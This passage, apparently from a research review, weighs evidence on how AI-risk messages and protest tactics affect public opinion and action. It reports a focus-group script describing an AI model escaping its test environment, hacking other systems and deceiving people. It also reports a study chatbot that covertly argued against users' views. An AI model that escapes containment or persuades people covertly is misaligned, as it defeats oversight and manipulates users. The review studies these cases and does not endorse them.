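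The balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to say they would sign anything, which is awkward for advocates who want to sound fair. The statement would have looked like a success in a study that measured only support for intervention.

The pessimistic statement also had little effect on which policies people supported. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly and by similar amounts after all three statements, including the optimistic one. The clearest exception was a tax on robots, which was more popular after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

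About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy preferences. If these people were spread across the groups in the original proportions, a direct comparison would have had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the full 6.7 points, but less than a 30% chance of detecting one half that size. The effect had probably shrunk but may not have disappeared.

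### Saying one will sign, and signing

Across all four groups, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition. About 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would.

Some of that gap comes from the survey's design. The researchers wanted to offer the Change.org link straight after the question, but the polling company did not allow it, so participants got the link at the end of the survey and had to leave for a public website. By then, some people who had sincerely said they would sign had probably lost interest. But a campaign's own supporters face similar obstacles, and a group that planned for 43% would get far fewer signatures than it expected.

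Intentions were also a poor guide to which petition would do best. In the comparison group, slightly more people chose the pessimistic petition (17%) than the balanced one (16%). Among those who actually signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one. Two of the statements shifted willing signers towards the balanced petition, but only by about four to six points, too little to explain the difference.

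The researchers could not trace signatures on Change.org back to the statements, so we don't know whether the pessimistic statement raised or lowered the number of real signatures. Even with perfect tracing, rare actions are hard to study. A trial needs about 5,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in signing from 3% to 4%.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) solved the tracing problem by building the petition into the survey. Its two experiments randomly assigned 14,779 UK adults to talk either with an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition or with one that discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address and completed the form. The petitions covered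 subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs, but none was about severe risks from AI.

The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. However, the approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their attitudes but the worst for getting them to sign.

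The correlations are based on only fifteen and eight data points, so the data are compatible with true values of about 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second. The strategies in the second experiment also had similar effects on signatures, between 16 and 24 points, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. The experiments give advocates a reason not to choose between messages based on their effect on attitudes alone, but they don't show that changing attitudes is useless.

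Hackenburg and colleagues found a plausible reason for the mismatch. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who did. A group trying to win new supporters may therefore need different messages from a group trying to get existing supporters to act. PauseAI US is closer to the second kind of group, because it believes that most Americans already want a pause.

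### Which messages people pick

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence against talking about extinction. It used a different kind of test, called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, to compare 18 short messages about AI. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 people in the US each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling.

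On average, messages about jobs ranked highest, closely followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six themes.

MaxDiff forces people to choose between messages, whereas many people give every message a high rating when asked to rate each one. Showing the messages in random sets also keeps any message from gaining an advantage by being compared only with weak ones. But randomization determined only which messages appeared together. There was no comparison group that saw no messages, and the researchers did not measure anyone's attitude before or after. The results therefore rank people's preferences but don't estimate how much any message changes what they think or do.

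A ranking can easily put a less persuasive message first. Suppose 100 people choose between a message about jobs and one about extinction. Seventy already worry about jobs and pick that message, so it ranks first, but it doesn't change their minds about anything. The other 30 pick the extinction message, and it persuades five of them to support a limit on frontier AI for the first time.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average. Without that message, people picked mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. A different writer might have produced better messages about extinction or worse ones about jobs.

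Trippenbach and colleagues argue that it will probably be hard to engage people with any message about extinction, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They add that three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass movement and few online searches about AI and extinction, whereas searches for AI regulation rose in August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

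These arguments are reasonable, but other movements have overcome the same obstacles. They themselves cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a film that mobilised the public, but argue that nuclear war was less abstract because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of other cities. If they are right, extinction messages should become more effective as people see AI systems cause serious damage. Their data also predate the rush of sign-ups to PauseAI's UK campaign in September 2026.

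Their focus groups raise a problem for the opposite strategy. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So even the most compelling of the 18 messages may not lead to a campaign.

### Extinction and everyday harms

Critics of extinction warnings often claim that these warnings distract the public from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three randomised experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the US. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation), or its benefits. A comparison group read no headlines.

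The catastrophic headlines made people more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Belief rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, and both increases remained statistically significant after correcting for the many hypotheses tested. The third experiment also measured belief on a ten-point scale, where it rose by 0.31 points, but that increase was not significant after the correction.

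Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction. The third and largest experiment found a small difference in the other direction. These results are fairly good evidence against a large distraction effect, at least within a single survey. The experiments cannot test whether years of extinction stories take up newspaper space or legislators' time that would otherwise go to bias and fraud.

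*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the result, concludes more broadly that people concerned about one risk of AI tend to be concerned about the others. The experiments are consistent with that, although they mostly show only that concern about one risk does not reduce concern about another. In the first experiment, the catastrophic headlines also raised belief that AI could cause immediate harms, but the evidence for this was weaker in the third.

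Like Trippenbach and colleagues, Hoes and Gilardi found that the public takes everyday harms more seriously than catastrophe. Participants in every group rated everyday harms as more likely. Yet the headlines about catastrophe changed beliefs about it, so people can be open to persuasion on a subject they rank low. The researchers also measured support for a petition on responsible AI development, but the main text of their article covers only how people rated the risks, so it doesn't show whether a change in belief leads to support for a policy.

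Advocates who want to keep talking about extinction can therefore reply that a message can be popular without being persuasive. They may also need support for a specific policy, which a popular message about something else might not provide. Someone alarmed about jobs could sensibly ask for retraining, unemployment benefits or a tax on robots, and someone alarmed about children could ask for age limits on chatbots. A government could grant all of these without slowing frontier development.

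Trippenbach and colleagues expect everyday concerns to make AI a more important political issue, and so create demand for wider measures that also reduce catastrophic risks. The low priority people give to extinction risk is a problem for those campaigning on it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the 26% of Americans who rejected a 2023 statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority. Their most common reason, given by 36%, was that other priorities mattered more. But the idea that everyday concerns lead to demand for wider measures is untested. Battiston and colleagues came closest to testing it, and their results are not encouraging, because support for regulation rose modestly and by similar amounts after all three of their statements.

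The choice also depends on how much a group is asking for. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, in which a majority preferred measures to make the deployment of AI safe to either an outright ban or leaving companies alone. A group that wants testing and incident reporting may need only to make an already popular policy seem more urgent, and warnings about jobs or children could do that. A group that wants a ban or a long pause has to persuade people to support something stricter than they currently prefer. It probably needs an argument that milder measures are inadequate, and the danger of extinction is the most obvious one.

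Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) pools survey experiments on more than 1,000 short political videos. Populist videos about AI, which attacked corporations and promised to guarantee jobs and incomes, raised support for the Democratic Party more than videos on other topics did. That helps a party whose goal is to win votes, but a video can do so without making anyone favour stricter safety rules.

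*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, attacked the study's leading questions and partisan purpose. Leading questions distort the accompanying polls but would not bias a randomized comparison between videos. ITIF's objection to the example script is more serious for advocates. The script warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and ITIF says this forecast has no credible basis. Even if an experiment shows that a false claim works, a group that uses it may lose the trust of the legislators it later has to brief.

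### A real incident in place of a warning

Extinction messages also have to seem believable. To learn how to achieve this, Engagious, a US firm that tests political messages, ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. The groups took dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they feel about each line. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the results.

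The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The August script instead described an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and concludes that a real example was needed to make catastrophic risks plausible.

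This may well be true. It fits the argument that people engage more readily with events than with abstractions, and it would explain why the testimony of company heads failed with people who distrust them. But two rounds of focus groups cannot isolate the cause. The second script also openly acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with a better-received one that AI is dehumanising. The participants in August may have been more worried from the start, or may have read other news about AI in the intervening weeks. People in a focus group also hear one another, so a single horrified participant can influence the rest. Engagious reports neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, so we cannot judge how much of the difference could be due to chance.

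These explanations would not be difficult to separate. A researcher could write one script with a gap in the middle and fill the gap at random with the executives' warnings, the Hugging Face story or nothing. Everything else would be the same, and everyone would take part in the same week.

In the first round, participants also backed six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives who disliked the idea of more regulation were more receptive to particular rules. Campaigns for these six policies may not need to frighten people about extinction, though none of the policies would halt AI development.

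### Asking people before and after

Campaigners who cannot run a trial often survey their own audience. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote about the danger of superhuman AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to Soares and took questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience at the start and end of the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies could proceed largely unimpeded.

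About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. The average rose most, by 12 percentage points, among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the group is far too small to establish a pattern.

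The study had no comparison group, but this is a smaller problem for an event of about an hour than for a campaign of several months, because unrelated news would have changed hardly anyone's opinion of AI that evening. Chance is also a poor explanation, given how many more people moved up than down. Social desirability bias is a bigger concern, because people answered the second survey in a room with an author who had just argued that the risk was high. The survey was anonymous, which reduces that bias but doesn't remove it.

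Forty people answered only the first survey, some perhaps because they were unimpressed. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise was 4.4 points among everyone who answered the first survey, compared with 6.4 among those who answered both.

The result also comes from an unusual audience. They had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and 93% already agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. People who had not chosen to come might have been harder to persuade, or easier, since more of them would have been new to the subject. Kestin and Soares did not survey the audience again, so it is unclear whether anyone still held the higher estimate a month later.

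A weaker method is to ask people whether their views have changed. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson randomly assigned 100 people to read one of four short texts on AI risk. Eighty came from an online panel, and 20 were friends and family. Wilson then asked whether the reading had affected their concern about catastrophic risks. Seventy-nine said they were more concerned, 19 reported no change and two were less concerned. A similar number said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

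The study's design cannot support Wilson's claim of a definitive finding that short texts can influence concern. Participants did not report their level of concern before reading, so the result depends on their own account of how much it had changed. The question's wording implied that the text might have had an effect, and the answer options included three degrees of greater concern but only one of less. Participants who were friends of the researcher had a reason to give encouraging answers. The study also had no comparison group that read something unrelated.

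Random assignment does allow a fair comparison between the four texts. A story about humanity gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but with 25 readers per text the differences were not statistically significant. Wilson also reports an effect size of 0.228 as a sign that the reading had a moderate impact on concern, but that statistic measures how much the four texts differed from one another. It would have been zero if all four had raised concern by the same amount, however large.

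### From a paid survey to ordinary life

Even a well-designed survey experiment guarantees attention that campaigns struggle to get, since real voters can scroll past a message. Battiston and colleagues did not let people continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared secret persuasion over weeks of chatbot use with the single, open attempt of a typical survey experiment. They built a chatbot that 3,160 people in three US states used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned these people to three groups. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an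 ordinary chatbot. After eight weeks, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the estimated shifts were about one percentage point from the covert persuasion and 21 from the open conversation.

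The main obstacle was low exposure. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But low exposure explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people who did receive the arguments. The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing favoured the open conversation too, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas some people in the covert group had last seen the arguments weeks earlier.

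Dividing every survey result by ten would be too simple. A campaign video is open about its purpose and can make a sustained argument, so its effect on someone who watches closely may resemble that of the open conversation, but its reach may be more like that of the covert one. Suppose a video about AI risk raises support for a pause from 50% to 60% among people paid to watch it, and a campaign then advertises it in a town where 5% of adults watch to the end. If the video works equally well on them and nobody else changes their mind, support in the town rises by half a point. A survey experiment needs about 385 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point effect. To have the same chance of detecting the half-point effect among everyone the campaign tried to reach, a study needs about 157,000 people per group.

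## Experiments in which people read about a protest

Researchers can test the effect of news about a protest in much the same way as they test a campaign message. They randomly assign people to read an article or watch a video about a peaceful march, a disruptive action such as a blockade, or something that doesn't involve a protest. Everyone then answers questions about the protesters, their cause and what they themselves intend to do. Comparing the march group with the no-protest group shows whether news of a march helps the cause. Several of the best-known studies compare only disruptive protest with peaceful protest, which shows which does better but not whether either helps the cause.

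In experiments on animal protests, disruptive tactics have usually lowered support, at least in the first minutes after people hear about them. The evidence that these tactics change what people do is much weaker.

### Faunalytics' survey and experiment

Faunalytics' *Planting Seeds* first surveyed 4,155 US adults about 16 kinds of animal advocacy they might have come across in the previous five years. Of these, 2,156 then answered questions about their reactions. Among those who remembered a disruptive protest, 26% said it had led them to eat fewer animal products, and 49% said it had made them angry at the protesters. For non-disruptive protests, the figures were almost 40% and about 20%.

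Faunalytics multiplied exposure by these self-reported effects and estimated that disruptive protests had led 4% of the US population, or around ten million adults, to eat fewer animal products. It warns that such figures are probably inflated, because people often misjudge why they changed their habits. Comparing people who had and hadn't seen a protest doesn't help much in measuring its effect either. Those who had seen a disruptive one scored higher on speciesism, the tendency to value humans above other animals. So did people who had read a book about farmed animal suffering, even though 72% of the readers who remembered their reaction said the book had made them eat fewer animal products.

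The researchers then ran an experiment with 2,405 non-vegans. They randomly assigned each person to one of ten kinds of advocacy, including videos of disruptive and non-disruptive protests, or to a control group that saw only a picture of farmed animals. They removed any plea to change one's diet so that they could compare the forms of advocacy rather than the requests. Immediately afterwards, participants could sign a petition for better animal welfare or pledge to change their diet. Two weeks later, 2,138 of them reported how many servings of animal products they had eaten in the past week.

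Faunalytics's main analysis, which it had registered in advance, compared each kind of advocacy with the control group across all participants and corrected for the number of comparisons. None of the ten kinds significantly changed consumption, pledges or petition-signing.

The findings against protests come from a second, exploratory analysis. The researchers split participants into meat-eaters (75%) and meat-avoiders (25%), who called themselves vegetarians, pescetarians or reducetarians (people who try to eat less meat). The researchers did not correct these results for the extra comparisons.

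| Participants and outcome | After a disruptive protest | After a non-disruptive protest |
|---|---|---|
| Meat-eaters: weekly servings of animal products | 0.6 more than the control group | No significant change |
| Meat-eaters: signing the petition | No significant change | No significant change |
| Meat-avoiders: weekly servings | No significant change | No significant change |
| Meat-avoiders: signing the petition (71% in the control group) | 44–50% | 44–50% |

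The large fall in signing rests on very few people. If the 605 meat-avoiders split evenly across the 11 conditions, about 39 of 55 signed in the control group and between 24 and 28 of 55 in each protest group. The margin of error on each difference is about 18 percentage points either way. The two protest results also aren't independent, because both are comparisons with the same control group. If that group happened to include unusually many people who were keen to sign, both kinds of protest would have appeared to backfire.

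Ten kinds of advocacy, two diet groups and three behaviours make 60 possible comparisons. About three of those would be significant at the 5% level even if no advocacy had any effect, and Faunalytics reports five. The pattern is also odd, because meat-eaters ate more after the disruptive video but were no less willing to sign, while meat-avoiders were less willing to sign but ate no more. The differences disappeared when Faunalytics grouped people by how much they had eaten before the experiment instead of by what they called themselves. Faunalytics suggests that meat-avoiders did not want to associate themselves with the protesters, but calls this an educated guess.

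Faunalytics nevertheless recommended against both kinds of protest. The protest group Direct Action Everywhere replied in *The Case for Systemic Change* by stressing the main result, that no kind of advocacy had worked. That is a fair reading of the registered analysis, which gives no more reason to abandon protests than leaflets. In *The Challenges Of Researching Animal Advocacy Protests*, Faunalytics later said its advice applied to protests meant to change individual behaviour, and asked other researchers to repeat the experiment.

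### Social Change Lab's test of tactics and messages

Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports a larger experiment, with 4,757 people in Britain who all cared more than average about animals. It covered three real types of action: disrupting a horse race, openly rescuing sheep and blockading KFC drive-throughs. It also varied the protesters' message, which either appealed to people's love of animals and wish to do the right thing, described the harm that farming does to animals and the environment, or presented a plant-based food system as the solution.

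Most of the nine combinations worsened people's attitudes towards animals, their support for pro-animal policies and their willingness to act, according to Animal Charity Evaluators. The KFC blockade did the most harm and the horse race disruption did the least. Social Change Lab also counts the solution-led message among the less effective ones. The experiment can't show why some actions did more harm than others, because the actions differ in their target, the animal concerned and the people they inconvenience.

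Social Change Lab expects that a representative sample would have reacted more negatively. That is plausible, but people who don't support a cause have little support to withdraw. In the Faunalytics experiment, the sympathetic meat-avoiders were the ones who stopped signing. Social Change Lab also believes the damage is temporary, because *Short and Long-Term Effects of Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* (Ostarek, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found that the backlash against a real horse race protest had disappeared after six months. But Social Change Lab suggests that the effects of repeatedly using unpopular tactics could compound. An experiment that surveys people only once cannot test either idea.

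Some of the hostility may be a response to a protest's subject rather than its tactics. In another experiment, people in the UK and Australia read about either a vegan protest or a control protest. Animal Charity Evaluators reports that the vegan protest made readers think worse of vegans and defend meat-eating more, whether or not it was disruptive. If people reject animal protests because they feel accused for eating meat, protests about AI may provoke less hostility.

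### Extreme tactics and support for the cause

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme actions, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of the six experiments they also supported the cause itself less, largely regardless of their own politics.

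A 2017 version of the research describes an experiment in which participants read about an invented animal rights group called Free the Vulnerable. Its members either marched peacefully or broke the law in one of two increasingly extreme ways, for example by breaking into an animal testing facility. Average support for the group was 3.07 after the march, fell to 2.60 after the extreme protest, and was about the same, at 2.62, after the highly extreme one. Participants also identified less with the group as its actions became more extreme, which the researchers think is why support fell.

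As Faunalytics points out, that experiment had no group that read about no protest, so it can't show whether the march raised support, the break-in lowered it, or both. People who say "I support the cause but not the methods" may have supported the cause more before they heard about the methods, and only a no-protest group can show whether they did. This matters for the common defence of disruptive protest that such people still support the cause.

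*Do Protests Work?*, a critical review of the evidence on protests, identifies four earlier literature reviews. One of them, a meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues (2021), pooled experiments in which people read news articles about violent or nonviolent protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the protesters' cause, with an SMD of 0.25. For violent protest the SMD was −0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.12, so it may have done slight harm or none. The average for nonviolent protest is encouraging, and better than the results for animal protests. However, the comparison gives little guidance to a campaigner choosing between marching past a building and sitting down in front of its entrance, because both are nonviolent.

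### How a radical group can help a moderate one

Two of the same researchers later studied how a radical group affects its allies. In Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, about 1,100 people each read about two invented animal rights groups. The researchers randomly varied the first group's aims and tactics. The group wanted either to improve factory farms and reduce meat-eating or to end all use of animals for food. It either held marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, doused delivery trucks with blood and entrails and, in some cases, advocated violence against farmers. The second group was the same for everyone and held peaceful demonstrations.

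| Average support for | When the first group was peaceful | When the first group was radical | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first group | 3.94 | 2.99 | −0.49 |
| The second, peaceful group | 5.01 | 5.25 | +0.14 |

In a preregistered second experiment on climate groups, with about 1,650 participants, the peaceful group's gain was the same size. Participants' willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions rose by a similar amount.

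Psychologists distinguish two ways one group can affect opinion of another. In a contrast effect, the moderates seem reasonable compared with the radicals, which produces a positive radical flank effect. In assimilation, people's dislike of the radicals spreads to the moderates, and the radical flank effect is negative. Simpson and colleagues found signs of contrast. After reading about radical tactics, participants saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more.

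The results of the two papers are therefore compatible. Extreme tactics reduce support for the group that uses them by about half a standard deviation and increase support for a peaceful ally by about a seventh of a standard deviation. Whether the movement benefits overall depends on which group negotiates with legislators and on how the tactics affect support for the cause.

The papers do differ on that last point. Feinberg and colleagues usually found that support for the cause fell, while Simpson and colleagues found no change in views on wider animal or climate issues. One possible reason is that everyone in the later experiments also read about a peaceful group, which may have offset any fall in support. Another is that the experiments were too small to detect a fall. With about 560 people per group, the animal rights experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of 0.17, so it could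 easily have missed a smaller effect.

Simpson and colleagues conclude that radical tactics produce the effect and radical aims do not. However, the averages in the animal rights experiment suggest that radical aims may weaken the effect of radical tactics. The first group's radical tactics raised support for the second group by 0.42 when the first group had moderate aims, but by only 0.05 when it wanted to end all use of animals for food. The difference between these figures fell just short of significance (p = 0.064), and the climate experiment showed only a weak version of the same pattern. It would be worth testing whether the pattern holds for AI, because Stop AI combines radical tactics with radical aims.

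The design also encourages participants to contrast the two groups, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, because they read about both within minutes. A voter who hears about a blockade and a lawful march months apart may remember only that AI protesters cause trouble. Because every participant read about two groups, the experiments show what happens when an ally turns radical, not what would happen without the ally.

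Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that radical protest can improve attitudes to moderate groups, but only briefly and among some audiences. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. The study tracked attitudes to Fridays for Future, a moderate climate group, as coverage of the more radical Last Generation rose and fell. In the 30 days after coverage of Last Generation increased, articles and comments in left-leaning media became more favourable to Fridays for Future than coverage of Fridays for Future alone would predict. Comments in right-leaning media became less favourable. The study found no lasting benefit over longer periods.

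People who comment on news sites are not typical readers, and the study is observational. Still, the political split it found is a reason for caution, because Simpson and colleagues found no difference between supporters of different parties. A campaign that needs votes from both sides of a legislature could lose support on one side while gaining it on the other.

Moderates may be able to influence which effect they get. Animal Charity Evaluators cites a 2025 study suggesting that moderates benefit more when people see them as clearly distinct from the radicals. PauseAI's refusal to take part in civil disobedience could therefore help it, provided the public knows that PauseAI and Stop AI are separate organisations.

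### From one forced reading to real news

Everyone in these experiments reads about a protest, so the results can overstate the effect of small protests. Faunalytics cites estimates that the median animal protest in the US has seven participants, and most people never hear about a protest of that size. James Ozden, who worked on the horse race study, argues that the experiments underrate disruptive protests. In a critique of Feinberg and colleagues' paper, he says that showing everyone one article removes the main advantage of radical actions, which is that they get far more coverage.

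However, more coverage helps only if readers react favourably. Suppose 1% of adults read about a march, 20% read about a blockade, and the blockade always does worse per reader.

| Protest | Effect on each reader's support | Effect across all adults |
|---|---|---|
| March | +2 points | +0.02 points |
| Blockade, if readers react mildly well | +0.5 points | +0.10 points |
| Blockade, if readers react mildly badly | −0.5 points | −0.10 points |

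An experiment that compares only the march with the blockade would favour the march in both cases, even though the blockade does five times as much good as the march in one case and does harm in the other. Researchers need the no-protest group to tell the two cases apart.

Most of these experiments also use invented groups and articles that the researchers wrote. Mayrhofer and colleagues note that studies of fictional climate groups tend to find negative effects, while studies of real groups more often find neutral or positive ones. They suggest that experiments capture people's first reaction to unfamiliar activists, which may weaken as people get used to the activists. Real coverage also passes through editors, who decide whether a story is about the protesters' demand, the traffic jam or the arrests.

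Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes an experiment that fixes several of these problems. The researchers collected every mainstream UK news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. They compared 2,573 people who each read one of the articles with 649 who read none. In the preliminary results, readers were more likely to name the environment as one of the country's top problems. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3% from a baseline of 47%, while the share who called themselves environmentalists fell by 5% from a baseline of 54%. Concern about climate change and intentions to act did not measurably change.

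The 3% rise in policy support is less certain than it looks, because a simple comparison between groups of this size has a margin of error of about four points either way. The rise is probably significant only after statistical adjustment. If it is real, people can support a protest's policies more while wanting less to do with the protesters. Vandeweerdt leans towards seeing policy support as more important, but people running a campaign that depends on recruiting volunteers might reasonably disagree. Each participant still read only one article, and had little choice about reading it.

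No experiment on the public can measure what a protest does to a company or a government. For example, a survey of newspaper readers would not have predicted the early gains of Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty or the crackdown that followed. From the late 1990s, the group tried to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British animal testing company. The press was hostile and some activists firebombed employees' cars, but several organisations cut ties with the company. According to Faunalytics, moderate organisers told interviewers that fear of the radicals was a large part of the reason. The company survived, and Animal Charity Evaluators describes how the authorities prosecuted many of the activists and introduced new policies against them.

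### What an experiment on AI protests would need

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read about a protest over AI. An experiment that compared articles about PauseAI's lawful marches and Stop AI's blockades could not show whether readers were reacting to the tactics or to the demands, because PauseAI asks for a pause and Stop AI for a permanent ban.

Researchers could separate the effect of a protest's tactics from the effect of its demands by writing four articles about an invented group. The group would either march or blockade an AI company's entrance, and would demand either a pause or a permanent ban. A fifth article would report the same AI news without a protest. It has to be about AI because otherwise researchers could attribute to the protest an effect that came from reminding people of the subject.

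| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| March for a pause against no protest | Whether a protest like PauseAI's helps |
| Blockade for a ban against no protest | Whether a protest like Stop AI's backfires |
| Blockade against march, same demand | The effect of the tactic |
| Ban against pause, same tactic | The effect of the demand |

After answering questions about AI policy, everyone would read the same description of PauseAI and say whether they supported it. Because one group would not have read about a protest, the answers would show how much support PauseAI gets with and without a radical ally. Half the participants could read the description a week later, to test whether PauseAI at first benefits from the contrast with the radical group but later loses support by association with it.

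The questions should cover milder rules as well as a pause, since a blockade might reduce support for a ban while making compulsory testing look moderate. Participants should also get the chance to sign a real petition or write to a legislator, and should answer the questions again some weeks later. Detecting an SMD of 0.14, the gain Simpson and colleagues found, takes about 800 people per group. That means 4,000 people for the five articles, and 8,000 if half of them read about PauseAI a week later. Comparing subgroups, such as people who already worry about AI and people who don't, would need more participants and a plan registered in advance to avoid the weakness of Faunalytics' diet groups.

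A follow-up could replace the invented articles with real coverage of PauseAI and Stop AI, sampled by readership as in Vandeweerdt's experiment. This would test the effect of the protests as newspapers report them, but it could not separate the effect of tactics from the effect of demands.

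## Opinion polls before and after a real protest

Researchers can measure the effect of a real protest by polling a sample of people shortly before it and again shortly after. These polls capture the effect of the newspaper coverage the protest actually gets, on a public that may or may not be paying attention. However, researchers do not randomly assign who hears the news. Social Change Lab has run several such polls on animal and climate protests in Britain.

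### The Grand National protest

On 15 April 2023, activists from Animal Rising got onto the track at Aintree and delayed the start of the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race. Social Change Lab polled 1,997 people before the race and 1,720 after it, according to Faunalytics' *Effects Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*. The people in the second poll had also answered the first, so the researchers could see how each person's answers had changed.

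In their study, Rogers, Ozden and colleagues found that people who had heard more about Animal Rising or its protest reported thinking more about animal welfare in the past week. But they agreed less that society has a broken relationship with animals and that it needs to change how it treats animals used for entertainment. People who had heard more about the protest itself also thought worse of vegans and saw less need to change how society treats animals used for food. Ostarek and colleagues report the same main result in their peer-reviewed 2025 article, that greater awareness went with more negative attitudes towards animals just after the protest.

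One finding depended on how the researchers measured awareness. People who had heard more about the protest were more likely to find it morally acceptable to use animals for entertainment, but people who had heard more about Animal Rising were not. The general pattern therefore deserves more weight than the result from any single question.

The backlash came only from people who already had fairly unfavourable views. Among people with very favourable views, greater awareness was associated with a positive shift, but the average still fell because this group was much smaller. This split helps explain how a protest could reduce public sympathy and still attract recruits in the same week. More than 400 media articles mentioned Animal Rising in a single day, and broadcasters and newspapers invited its spokespeople to over 60 interviews. Sign-ups to take action with the group rose sharply. Donations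 in the days after the race were the highest of the year so far, except for one day in February.

These records improve on a poll by counting what people did, but they are still before-and-after comparisons. Sign-ups first jumped when a journalist leaked the plans, and peaked again in the days before the race. News of the planned disruption may therefore have recruited people, in addition to the disruption itself. Some recruits probably joined to take part, and might otherwise have joined later in the year. Donations could also jump without a Grand National, as they did on the unexplained day in February.

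### Who notices a protest

People who hear about a protest differ from people who don't, and those differences can look like an effect of the protest. Suppose 100 racing fans and 100 other people answer a poll after the race. The fans average 4 on a seven-point scale of sympathy for animals, the others average 5, and the protest has changed nobody's mind. Eighty of the fans and 30 of the others have heard of the protest. Those who have heard of it then average 4.3, and those who haven't average 4.8. Comparing these averages could lead an analyst to conclude, wrongly, that the protest had lowered sympathy by half a point.

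Social Change Lab's researchers avoided this mistake by comparing how people's answers changed. Each fan in the example gives the same answer before and after the race, so the average change is zero both among those who heard of the protest and among those who didn't. The method removes the influence of anything about a person that stays the same, such as age, upbringing or a long-standing love of racing.

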